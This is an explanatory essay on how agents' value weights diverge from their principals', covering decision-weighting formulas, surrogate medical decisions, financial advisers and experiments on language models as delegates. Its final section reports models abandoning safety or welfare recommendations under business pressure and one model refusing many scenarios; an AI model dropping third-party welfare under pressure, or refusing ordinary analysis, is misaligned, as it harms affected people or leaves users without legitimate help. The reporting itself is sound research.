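Critics had also told Dawes that correlation was the wrong measure. He replied that most social decisions involve picking the best of several alternatives, and that correlation is suitable because it reflects their ranking so well. This defence is good when someone selects from a broad pool. With uncorrelated, bell-shaped scores, as in the random searches described earlier, a committee that used equal weights instead of weights of 3 to 1 would still get 89% of the possible gain over a random pick. The defence fails for options that lie along a trade-off curve, as the previous example shows.

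### Cars and police bullets

The Automobile Club of Southern California had set weights for 11 attributes of cars. McClelland reports that Newman scored 24 cars using both these weights and equal weights. The car ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points under the club's weights, 13% less than the 68 points of the club's best car. Newman also tried weights based only on the club's ranking of the attributes, from 11 for the most important down to 1 for the least. These gave the same top car as the club's exact weights.

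The other case comes from Denver, where the police wanted new handgun ammunition in 1974. Hammond and Adelman asked a panel of experts to rate 80 bullets on stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso couldn't fire back) and severity of injury (the chance that the person would die within two weeks). Whatever the weights on these two ratings, only three of the bullets could come first.

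| Bullet | Score for stopping | Score for avoiding injury | Best when the weight on stopping is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least injury | 0 | 1 | Below 0.33 |
| Compromise | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Most stopping | 1 | 0 | Above 0.54 |

An official with a weight of 0.6 on stopping and one with a weight of 0.95 would choose the same bullet. But if the principal's weight were 0.4 and the agent's 0.6, the agent's choice would give the principal only 64% of the best total. An agent with equal weights would choose the compromise bullet, which gives a principal with a weight of 0.7 on stopping only 65% of the best total.

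Dawes presents the same case as a success for equal weights. The police and their opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, had been arguing about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and left the ballistics to the experts. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped people more effectively than the police's existing bullet and was less likely to injure them or bystanders. The city council adopted it.

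Since the new bullet was better than the old one on every count, any positive weights would have favoured the change. The improvement came from scoring all the candidates, and different weights might have improved on the old bullet in a different way. Dawes points out that only eight of the bullets were efficient, so any weighting would have picked one of those, but McClelland's figures show that a principal could lose more than a third of the value by choosing the wrong one.

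Equal weighting also involved a value judgement. Hammond and Adelman used three attributes for bullets, namely stopping, injury and harm to bystanders. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave harm about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping about one-third. On McClelland's scales, the best bullet changes at almost exactly those weights.

### Knowing only the order of importance

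An agent may know which attributes matter most to the principal without knowing by how much. Several formulas turn such an order into weights. The rank-sum formula is the one Newman used for the cars. The rank-order centroid gives each attribute the average of all the weights it could have under that order. For $N$ attributes, the one in position $i$ gets

$$w_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=i}^{N}\frac1j.$$

For three attributes, this gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, while rank-sum weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

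On McClelland's circular arc, the principal loses at most 11% under either formula if the agent knows which of two attributes matters more, and up to 29% if the agent always uses equal weights.

Barron and Barrett (1996) compared three such formulas in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. All were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the centroid was the most accurate. Danielson (2023) writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that, until then, many people thought equal weights worked well enough that asking for anything more precise was wasted effort.

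*Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. A program generates options and a set of "true" weights, finds the best option under those weights, and checks whether the same option is best under a simpler set of weights. The hit rate is the share of trials in which the two sets agree on the best option. The ranges below cover different ways of drawing the true weights.

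| Weights used | 3 attributes, 3 options | 6 attributes, 6 options | 9 attributes, 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66–72% | 54–63% | 47–59% |
| Most important attribute only | 78–87% | 47–59% | 31–46% |
| Order of importance | 84–87% | 79–85% | 76–84% |
| Order, plus how large each gap is | 92–94% | 85–88% | 81–85% |

The third row uses a formula called sum reciprocal, which blends two older ones, and the fourth uses an extension of it. Knowing the order helps a great deal when there are many attributes, and also knowing the gaps adds comparatively little. The gaps can even make the results worse if the formula handles them badly. With six attributes, adding the gaps lowered one method's hit rate from 79% to 65%. Likewise, explaining more to an agent helps a principal only if the agent turns the explanation into sensible weights.

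Hit rates don't measure the size of the mistakes. An agent who misses the best of nine options a fifth of the time may, most of those times, be choosing an option that is almost as good.

The results also depend on how researchers simulate the true weights. Lakmayer and Danielson used two main methods. One divides a fixed total, such as 100 points, at random among the attributes. The other rates each attribute separately and then rescales the ratings, which gives flatter weights. With nine attributes, the most important one gets an average weight of 0.31 under the first method and 0.21 under the second. With 12 attributes and 12 options, switching from the first method to the second lowered the centroid formula's hit rate from 83% to 74% and raised the rank-sum formula's from 73% to 88%. Kunsch and Ishizaka (2019), in *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis*,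 had already warned that which formula performs best depends entirely on how researchers define the space of possible weights.

Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight rank-based formulas with a large sample of weights that people had given in real decision analyses. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average. The centroid did relatively poorly, despite doing well in simulations. A formula that multiplies each weight by 0.716 to get the next did about as well as sum reciprocal on three of the four measures. For three attributes, it gives weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which are much flatter than the centroid's. This makes the simulations with flatter weights look more realistic, though using weights close to someone's own doesn't guarantee making the same choice.

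### Choosing a weight-loss drug

IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European research project on drug safety, applies the random-weights method described earlier to a medical decision. It compares three weight-loss drugs and a placebo on five criteria: achieving a 10% weight loss, the change in HDL cholesterol, and psychiatric, cardiovascular and gastrointestinal disorders. The analysis used 100,000 random draws under each of four assumptions about the weights, and every draw also varied the drugs' effects to reflect uncertainty in the medical data.

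| What the analysts assumed about the weights | How often sibutramine came first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
| A range for each | 82% |
| An order of importance | 82% |
| Exact values from an elicitation exercise | 83% |

Even with exact weights, sibutramine failed to rank first in 17% of draws, entirely because of uncertainty about the drugs' effects. With no information about the weights, the figure rose only to 26%. For this decision, a principal would have had more reason to worry about an agent's medical knowledge than about its values.

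The assumptions also differed more than the results suggest. The order of importance placed gastrointestinal disorders last, but the exact weights placed them second, behind weight loss. Sibutramine came out ahead under both. IMI PROTECT warns that weights may matter more in other cases, and the bullets are one example.

### Investors with different utility functions

The two parties may also use different formulas to value the same attribute. Economists describe an investor's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. In *Comparison of Alternative Utility Functions in Portfolio Selection Problems*, Kallberg and Ziemba (1983) calculated the best portfolios for several kinds of utility function. Functions with quite different formulas led to similar portfolios if they had similar absolute risk aversion, which measures how much expected return an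 investor would give up to avoid a small risk.

They assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. The average and the variance then describe everything about a portfolio, so the investor faces a simple trade-off between two attributes. In the easiest case, the investor maximises

$$\text{expected return}-\frac{A}{2}\times\text{variance},$$

where $A$ is the investor's risk aversion. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A client with $A=2.5$ would put half of the money in shares. An adviser with $A=3$ would put in 42%, which costs the client under 3% of the benefit of being able to buy shares. An adviser who is twice as risk-averse as the client would put in 25% and lose a quarter of the benefit.

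Buccola's *Portfolio Selection Under Exponential and Quadratic Utility* compares two common utility functions on a California farmer's marketing problem. In some cases, the functions lead to the same portfolio only if their risk aversion is equal. In others, equal risk aversion is enough but not necessary, so a client and an adviser can choose the same portfolio even if their risk aversion differs.

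Kallberg and Ziemba considered it safe to substitute a more convenient utility function over horizons of up to a year. The substitution is less safe for investments with lopsided returns. A fund that usually gains a little but occasionally loses almost everything can have the same average return and variance as an ordinary fund, yet two investors who agree about small risks may disagree strongly about it.

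### From calculations to real delegates

Many of the comparisons listed in Chergui and Jiménez-Martín's *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses* (2024) use simulated decisions, and a random draw of weights is a poor model of an agent. For example, Jia, Fischer and Dyer's *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) tested how well equal, rank-based and more exact weights perform when people's judgements contain random errors that average out to zero. Such errors are a reasonable model of a principal who is unsure of the weights, but not of a profession that consistently cares more about one attribute than its clients do, because its errors all lean the same way. Even the weights in Burk and Nehring's sample don't show how far an agent's weights differ from its principal's, because that would require weights from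 both.

The calculations also assume that both parties give the options the same scores and that the agent applies its weights consistently. Dawes gives evidence that consistency matters too. Eighty Illinois graduate students tried to predict the grades in the first example from the same ten measures, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula using the weights that best described each student's own predictions raised the correlation to 0.50 because, unlike the student, it treated similar cases alike. Replacing each student's weights with equal ones raised it to 0.60, a smaller gain than the one from consistency.

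In the other four comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan collected, switching to equal weights helped at least as much as consistency did. But formulas based on the judges' own weights beat the judges in all five. In the one published exception that Dawes knew of, 43 bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies were right 74% of the time, against 72% for formulas based on their judgements. A reanalysis that rescaled the financial data reversed the result for most of the officers. These studies all tested predictions with a right answer, so they may exaggerate how erratic people are when they apply values they hold firmly.

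A principal can still use an agent who combines information badly. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored various features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the doctors' feature scores did predict survival. In such a case, the principal could ask the expert only for the scores and weight them with a formula.

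## Studies of people who decide for others

The calculations in the previous section required assumptions about how an agent's weights differ from the principal's. A more direct method is to ask both people the same question separately and compare their answers. Medical researchers do this with patients and the relatives who might decide for them. Researchers who study financial advisers usually can't, so they look at what clients of the same adviser have in common. Laboratory experimenters can tell the agent exactly what the principal wants.

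An agent may choose differently from the principal because the agent weighs the outcomes differently, misunderstands what the principal wants, or has something to gain. Clearer instructions help only if the agent misunderstood, and a change in pay helps only if the agent was choosing for gain.

### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can't make a medical decision and hasn't named anyone to make it, most US states direct doctors to the next of kin. The relative, called a surrogate, has to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under this standard, called substituted judgment, the surrogate must in effect use the patient's weights instead of their own. Often no treatment is medically best, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

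Nobody can check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers describe hypothetical cases to patients who can still answer. For example, they ask patients to imagine that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke and probably won't wake, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. Each surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

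Someone who knew only what most people want would do better than chance at predicting a patient's yes-or-no choice. In a follow-up, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same researchers tested a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. The researchers had to leave out scenarios that the rule didn't cover, and they suspect the remaining ones were easier than average. They expected a rule that also used traits such as age and gender to beat surrogates, but lacked the data to build one.

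High agreement can mean very little when nearly everyone gives the same answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compared the answers of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, who agreed 76.5% of the time overall. The table shows how often surrogates matched their patients, and how often always guessing the patients' most common answer would have been right. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often each group says yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

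| Choice offered | Surrogates' agreement | Most common answer every time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Giving the same answer for every patient is more accurate than the surrogates in every comparison, but it can't identify a patient with unusual wishes. Surrogates' predictions helped only a little in identifying such patients. When a surrogate said the patient would join the standard trial, the patient wanted to join in 9 of 27 cases (33%), compared with 20% of cases when the surrogate said the patient wouldn't.

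Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand seems to help surrogates less than one would expect. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, neither prior discussion nor letting patients choose their own surrogate made predictions more accurate, and several studies found that doctors predicted worse than surrogates. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, lists an exception, a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions apparently only made surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates who feel surer without being more accurate may be harder to correct.

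The later review found a median agreement of 71% across studies. Half of the studies fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites another systematic review, which found that surrogates were more accurate in extreme scenarios, when they had to give a definite answer, and when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. If that instruction makes a difference, some surrogates who don't receive it must be answering a different question, such as what would be best for the patient.

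*Prediction of life-story narrative* also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use a statistical prediction of the patient's wishes because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A better prediction wouldn't change these surrogates' decisions, since they knowingly apply different weights from the patient's.

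Many surrogates also assume that the patient is like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what the partner would do. Their predictions were similar to their own choices. Assuming similarity is a mistake about the principal's weights, but in a single decision it looks the same as imposing one's own. In either case, a patient would do better with a like-minded surrogate, as the ally principle recommends. Surrogates whom patients chose were no more accurate, which suggests that patients choose by something else, perhaps closeness or trust.

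The direction of the errors varies. In the stroke study, surrogates wrongly turned down the standard trial 34 times and wrongly accepted it 18 times. This could happen if unsure surrogates gave the more common answer. But most patients wanted to join the adaptive trial, and surrogates still wrongly turned it down more often than they wrongly accepted it (59 times versus 43), though a gap that size could be chance. Batteux and colleagues instead found that participants were more willing to accept a life-saving treatment that might reduce quality of life when deciding for their partner. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from differences in attitudes to risk, even among surrogates who believe they should respect their partner's wishes.

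All these studies measure how often surrogates disagree with patients, but their percentages don't show how much a patient would lose as a result. In some mismatches, the patient probably found the options nearly equal, which would fit with the better accuracy in extreme scenarios. Some patients might even answer differently if asked again. If a patient's own answer changed 15% of the time, a surrogate who knew the patient's settled view perfectly would still match only 85% of answers. But later decisions can't make up for a wrong one about life support, so 68% agreement could still include some very large losses.

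### How much of a portfolio comes from the adviser

Financial advisers make similar decisions for many clients, so researchers can see whose preferences the portfolios reflect. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used records from four Canadian firms, with over 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients, to study the share of each client's portfolio held in equities. Advisers did respond to their clients, as this share averaged 40% for the least risk-tolerant clients and 80% for the most risk-tolerant. But all the recorded client traits together, including age, income and investment horizon, explained only 12% of the variation in the share. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and adviser identity and client traits together explained 30%.

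To measure an adviser's effect, the researchers fit an equation of the form

$$y_{iat}=\mu_a+\mu_t+\theta X_{it}+\varepsilon_{iat},$$

where $y_{iat}$ is the risky share of client $i$ with adviser $a$ in year $t$. The term $\theta X_{it}$ is what the client's traits predict, $\mu_t$ captures changes that affect everyone in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{iat}$ is whatever is left over. The adviser effect, $\mu_a$, is how much more or less in equities an adviser's clients hold than their traits and the year would predict. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raises the risky share by 20 percentage points.

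This number alone doesn't prove that advisers cause the difference, because cautious people may look for cautious advisers and the recorded traits may not capture the kind of caution they share. Foerster and colleagues therefore followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned. Suppose a client holds 50% in equities and moves to an adviser whose other clients hold 20 percentage points more in equities than the old adviser's clients. The client would stay near 50% if the similarity among an adviser's clients came only from matching, and would move towards 70% if it came only from the adviser. Clients moved away from the old adviser's usual allocation and towards the new one's.

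With displaced clients, researchers can also replace the recorded traits with a separate effect for each client, which captures every lasting difference between clients, recorded or not. Foerster and colleagues' 2014 draft of the study did this for equities in new investments, and Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero's 2018 draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* did it for fund fees. The table shows how much of the variation each set of information explains.

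| What the researchers tried to explain | Client information only | Client and adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Risky share, from recorded client traits | 12% | 30% |
| Share of equities in Canadian funds, from recorded client traits | 4% | 28% |
| Risky share of displaced clients' new investments, from all lasting client differences | 31.3% | 47.5% |
| Fund fees of displaced clients, from all lasting client differences | 30.7% | 47.9% |

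Advisers look much more important than clients in the first two rows partly because the recorded traits are a poor summary of what clients want. In the third row, adviser effects alone would explain 30.3%, almost exactly as much as client effects alone. So the adviser matters about as much as all the client's lasting characteristics combined, which is still a lot given that the adviser's job is to fit the portfolio to the client.

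Few displaced clients chose a new adviser to match their own preferences, although in principle they could have. In the 2018 draft, 85% kept an account at the same firm, and 87% of those went to the same new adviser as the old adviser's other clients.

### Advisers who invest the way they advise

An adviser's own portfolio is the best predictor of their effect on clients' portfolios. In the 2014 draft, an extra 10 percentage points of equities in the adviser's portfolio was associated with an extra 2.5 points in the clients' portfolios, after adjusting for client traits. This could reflect the adviser's attitude to risk or a belief about how well equities will perform.

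In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined whether advisers recommended expensive funds only to earn commissions. Advisers who did so should buy cheaper funds for themselves. But advisers' own funds had average annual expenses of 2.44%, slightly more than the 2.35% for their clients' funds. Advisers also chased recent winners and traded often, as their clients did. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments.

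Advisers do not seem to have bought expensive funds to set a convincing example, since clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, and advisers kept buying such funds after leaving the industry. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believe in bad investments. In their 2018 draft, they do not rule out conflicts of interest altogether. Some advisers in the sample may still follow their commissions, advisers elsewhere may behave differently, and a firm that profits from expensive funds could hire people who sincerely like them.

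A closer match in values would do little to help these advisers' clients. An adviser who shares the client's goals exactly but is wrong about how to reach them will lose the client as much money as the adviser loses personally.

In a 2024 US survey, reported in *What Stock Allocations Do Advisors Recommend*, Aubry and Yin (2025) asked 400 advisers to recommend a share of stocks for the same imaginary client, a retired couple aged 65 with moderate risk tolerance. Because every adviser saw the same couple, differences in their recommendations can't be explained by how advisers and clients are matched. The average recommendation was 48%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When the couple had low risk tolerance instead, the average fell to 30%, a drop as large as the standard deviation among advisers.

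Advisers who earned more of their income from fees charged as a percentage of clients' assets recommended more stocks, while their stated beliefs about the risks and returns of stocks made no detectable difference. These results don't clearly favor incentives over beliefs as the explanation, because advisers who like stocks may also prefer to be paid this way, and a survey answer may be a worse guide to someone's beliefs than their own investments. The two studies also looked at different decisions. Commissions may affect how much an adviser puts into stocks even if they don't affect which funds the adviser considers good.

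### What clients lose

The adviser studies come closer than the medical ones to measuring value loss because they report fees and returns. Foerster and colleagues estimate that advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds, which automatically adjust their mix of investments as people age.

The adviser's influence on risk, the most striking result in these studies, may be a much smaller problem than the extra fees on the funds. The client in the previous section's portfolio example does best with half of the money in shares. An adviser who puts in 70% does as much harm as an annual fee of 0.2%. The extra fees would cost the client more than seven times as much.

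The extra risk could even benefit clients. *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 37,000 advised Canadian retirees. They kept 60% to 70% of their portfolios in equities well into old age, about twice the share that unadvised retirees hold. Clients' recorded traits explained 7.1% of the variation in equity share, and adding the adviser raised this to 36%. Among displaced clients, adding the adviser raised the figure from 11% to 46%. Retired advisers held portfolios similar to their clients'.

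In the model that Cole and colleagues use, people without advisers own few shares because they are too pessimistic, expecting only 40% of the extra return that shares have earned historically. An adviser who corrects this is worth a fee of 0.6% to 1.5% a year, depending on whose beliefs about returns one uses to judge the result. But this assumes that unadvised people have the wrong beliefs, and one can't tell from their holdings alone whether they instead dislike risk more. If they do, the same adviser is pushing them into portfolios they don't want.

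### Choosing for someone whose preferences are known

Experiments can separate knowing what someone wants from acting on it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes experiments by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, in which people faced choices such as a sure $5 or an even chance of $10. After seeing some of a stranger's choices, participants predicted new ones correctly about 80% of the time. When they chose for the stranger, 76% of their choices matched what the stranger wanted. Mistaken predictions could therefore account for most of the mismatches, and a net 4 percentage points came from people who didn't act on what they had learned. Participants often moved the mouse first towards the option they liked themselves and then corrected course, which may explain why they sometimes failed to choose what they knew the stranger wanted.

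People may also predict others' choices from their own preferences. A study described by Turhan (2026), in *New publication in iScience*, experimentally shifted participants' attitudes to risk and found that they used their own way of deciding to predict other people's choices. They didn't seem to do this when predicting the choices of people with very strong attitudes to risk. Projecting like this is reasonable when the other person is similar and information is scarce, but it should stop once the agent knows what the other person would choose.

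Buckle and Luhan (2023), in *Do as I Do*, tested whether it does. They gave 200 people in the United Kingdom £2.25 each and let them invest any part of it. An investment had a two-thirds chance of being lost and a one-third chance of returning the stake plus 250%. Participants first invested for themselves. Then, for each amount that another participant, the client, might have chosen to invest, they decided how much to invest on the client's behalf. They knew the client's choice and earned nothing from the client's investment, so neither ignorance of the client's wishes nor a conflict of interest could explain a departure from those wishes.

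Deciders still departed from their clients' preferences after learning them. Both parties' preferences affected the investment, but the decider's own preference predicted it substantially better than the client's. Buckle and Luhan call this paternalism, meaning that the deciders thought they knew better. The deciders gave safety either more or less weight than their clients did.

Buckle and Luhan also found that people departed further from a client's choice when it differed more from their own. Always splitting the difference could produce this pattern even if larger disagreements don't make people more paternalistic. Someone who would personally invest £2 would then invest 25p more than a client who wanted £1.50, and 75p more than one who wanted 50p. The results also measure distance in money rather than value loss. Investing 50p more than the client wanted raises the client's average winnings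 by about 8p but adds risk, so how much the client minds depends on how much they dislike risk.

The principal's wishes had more influence in other experiments. In *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), some participants knew for certain which of two options another person preferred. That preference and their own did not differ significantly in how much they influenced the decision, though this doesn't prove that their influence was equal. In the three experiments on medical and financial risks in *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions*, people's predictions of what others wanted helped to predict what they chose for them. But the predictions and choices differed on average, and participants who took high risks for themselves seemed unwilling to take them for others. So people may sometimes use a third set of weights, neither their own nor the principal's, which they consider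 suitable for decisions about other people.

These experiments mostly leave out the agent's own interests, which matter in many real cases. In *I Choose For You* (2026), people weighed the other person's gains against their own money. A significant fraction were selfish, which an experiment with nothing at stake for the agent would not reveal. Such an experiment also underestimates how many people have similar attitudes to risk for themselves and for others.

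Professionals may also misunderstand how much risk a client wants. In *You can't always get what you want*, Stefan, Holmén and colleagues (2022) had 408 finance professionals invest either for themselves or for members of the public, who asked for a particular level of risk. The professionals who invested for themselves made better decisions than the public did, but those who invested for clients didn't, whether they received a fixed fee or pay tied to the client's result. They tried to follow the requests, but the portfolios for clients who had asked for different levels of risk overlapped considerably. Stefan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people perceive risk. A client who asks for "moderate" risk may get what the professional considers moderate. Similarly, two people who state the same weight for safety can disagree if they have different ranges in mind.

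## Experiments on language models as delegates

Experimenters can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the same question 50 times without it remembering its earlier answers. They can also retrain it to hold a chosen set of value weights. A client can't do either with a financial adviser. Both methods help experimenters distinguish an agent that doesn't know the principal's weights from one that knows them but applies others, which was hard to do in the studies of relatives and advisers.

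### The weights a model applies by default

If a user says nothing about risk, the model still has to treat it somehow. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated how twelve models available in June 2026 did so. Each model chose between pairs of portfolios and had to answer with a single letter. The estimates assume that a model values a portfolio at

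$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is the model's risk aversion.

Every model was risk-averse, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. At a $\beta$ of 0.0057, a portfolio with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 ties with one that has an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30. By these estimates, eight of the models would take the riskier portfolio and four the safer one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both made by OpenAI, would choose differently.

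A user with Qwen's risk aversion who delegated this choice to Ministral would lose the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return. A user with Ministral's risk aversion who delegated it to Qwen would lose 5 points, which is more than the safer portfolio is worth to that user.

The models' choices mostly fitted a stable set of preferences. They rejected options that were worse on both counts, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But when both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one label. Adding a clearly inferior third option also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. A model that behaves this way violates the assumption behind the "driver's test" for robots that the agent always takes the best action under one fixed reward function. This matters mainly when options are nearly tied, because whoever arranges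 the list may then determine which one the model chooses.

Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered without reasoning first. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) used longer tasks, including steering a drone through wind and investing money, and reports that some models have a stable attitude to risk.

Default weights on different people's interests look less stable. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, each with requests on behalf of five interests. The model ranked the interests, and Park used the rank-sum formula from the section on calculations to give them weights of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, from first to last. Park tested the model before and after alignment training, in which a company trains a model towards goals such as honesty and avoiding harm.

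| | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' average weight | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Customers' average weight | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Total distance from equal weights | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Training replaced one bias with another of about the same size. The largest possible distance under this formula is 0.40, so neither version was close to neutral.

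In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski had the same trained model manage a simulated firm. It ranked the groups differently there, putting employees and shareholders ahead of consumers and society. Their 1,000 problems gave each group's gain or loss in dollars, whereas Park's requests gave no amounts. Decision analysts also warn against asking people which group matters more without saying how much is at stake. Park's weights describe how the model lists the groups, but may not predict which option it would pick.

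*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When tested with concrete dilemmas instead of a questionnaire about values, nine of the models gave conformity a lower priority, and all ten gave benevolence and tradition a higher one. A principal who wants to know a model's value weights should therefore test it on decisions like the ones it will make.

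### How far pressure moves a recommendation

Park's main experiment concerns a company that buys a model from a vendor and wants different advice from the advice it gives by default. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations the model can realistically produce, given how the vendor trained it. Suppose the model recommends option B with probability $p_0$ when the question is neutral. The set contains every probability $p$ that satisfies

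$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\ \le\ \kappa.$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The limit $\kappa$ is the room for movement that the vendor's training leaves. To make A the more common recommendation, the company has to push $p$ below one half, which requires $\kappa$ to be at least

$$-\tfrac12\ln\bigl[4p_0(1-p_0)\bigr].$$

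Park calls this the reversal threshold. It is 0.51 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) when the default answer has a probability of 0.90, 1.61 nats at 0.99 and 2.76 nats at 0.999.

Park wrote 20 scenarios covering physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, tests of a food product show contamination that is within the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the contamination, and option B is to halt production and find the source. In every scenario, option B was the one that fitted vendors' published aims.

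Each model answered every scenario 50 times with a neutral question and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanded profits, bankruptcy was months away, or competitors had already chosen A. The models were OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the October 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the scenarios.

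A reversal means that a model favoured B under the neutral question and A under pressure.

| | Llama before alignment training | Llama after | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where B was the default | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reversals under pressure | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |
| Average chance of B in those scenarios, neutral question | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
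| The same, under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |

Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, gpt-5-mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Claude's only reversal was to leave long-term contractors without employee benefits when the company faced bankruptcy.

Park concludes that alignment training determines much of the advice in advance, and that better prompting can't solve this. But the reversal rates exaggerate the contrast. The untrained Llama started with a close to 50% chance of choosing B, so a small change could reverse its choice. Its average chance of choosing B fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 10 for the trained version. The drop for gpt-5-mini was 26 points, so by this measure one of the commercial models was more responsive than the untrained Llama.

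The threshold doesn't explain the difference between the two commercial models either. Both chose B every time under the neutral question, so their estimated thresholds are identical, at 0.66 nats or more. Yet gpt-5-mini reversed 15 times as often as the other. Under threat of bankruptcy, it went from always choosing to replace a supplier with poor working conditions to never choosing it, a shift of more than 2 nats even after allowing for sampling error. Nobody can observe $\kappa$ directly, and a model may fail to reverse only because the pressure was weak.

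### Fixed values, caution or prompt design

A model that keeps recommending B might care more about safety or honesty than the company does, or it might want what is best for the company and believe that A is bad for business. Park based the scenarios on real cases, including the Boeing 737 MAX, the Ford Pinto and Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the cheaper or more convenient choice ended badly for the firm. An adviser who knew this history and cared only about profit might therefore also choose B. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

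The wording of the prompts could also explain some of the rigidity. The prompts described the model as a business advisor and required a single-letter answer, so it couldn't recommend a compromise or ask a question. They didn't specify how much weight the company put on anything. The safer option was always second and labelled B, so a habit of favouring one letter would look like a value, though gpt-5-mini's complete reversals show that such a habit can't be the whole explanation.

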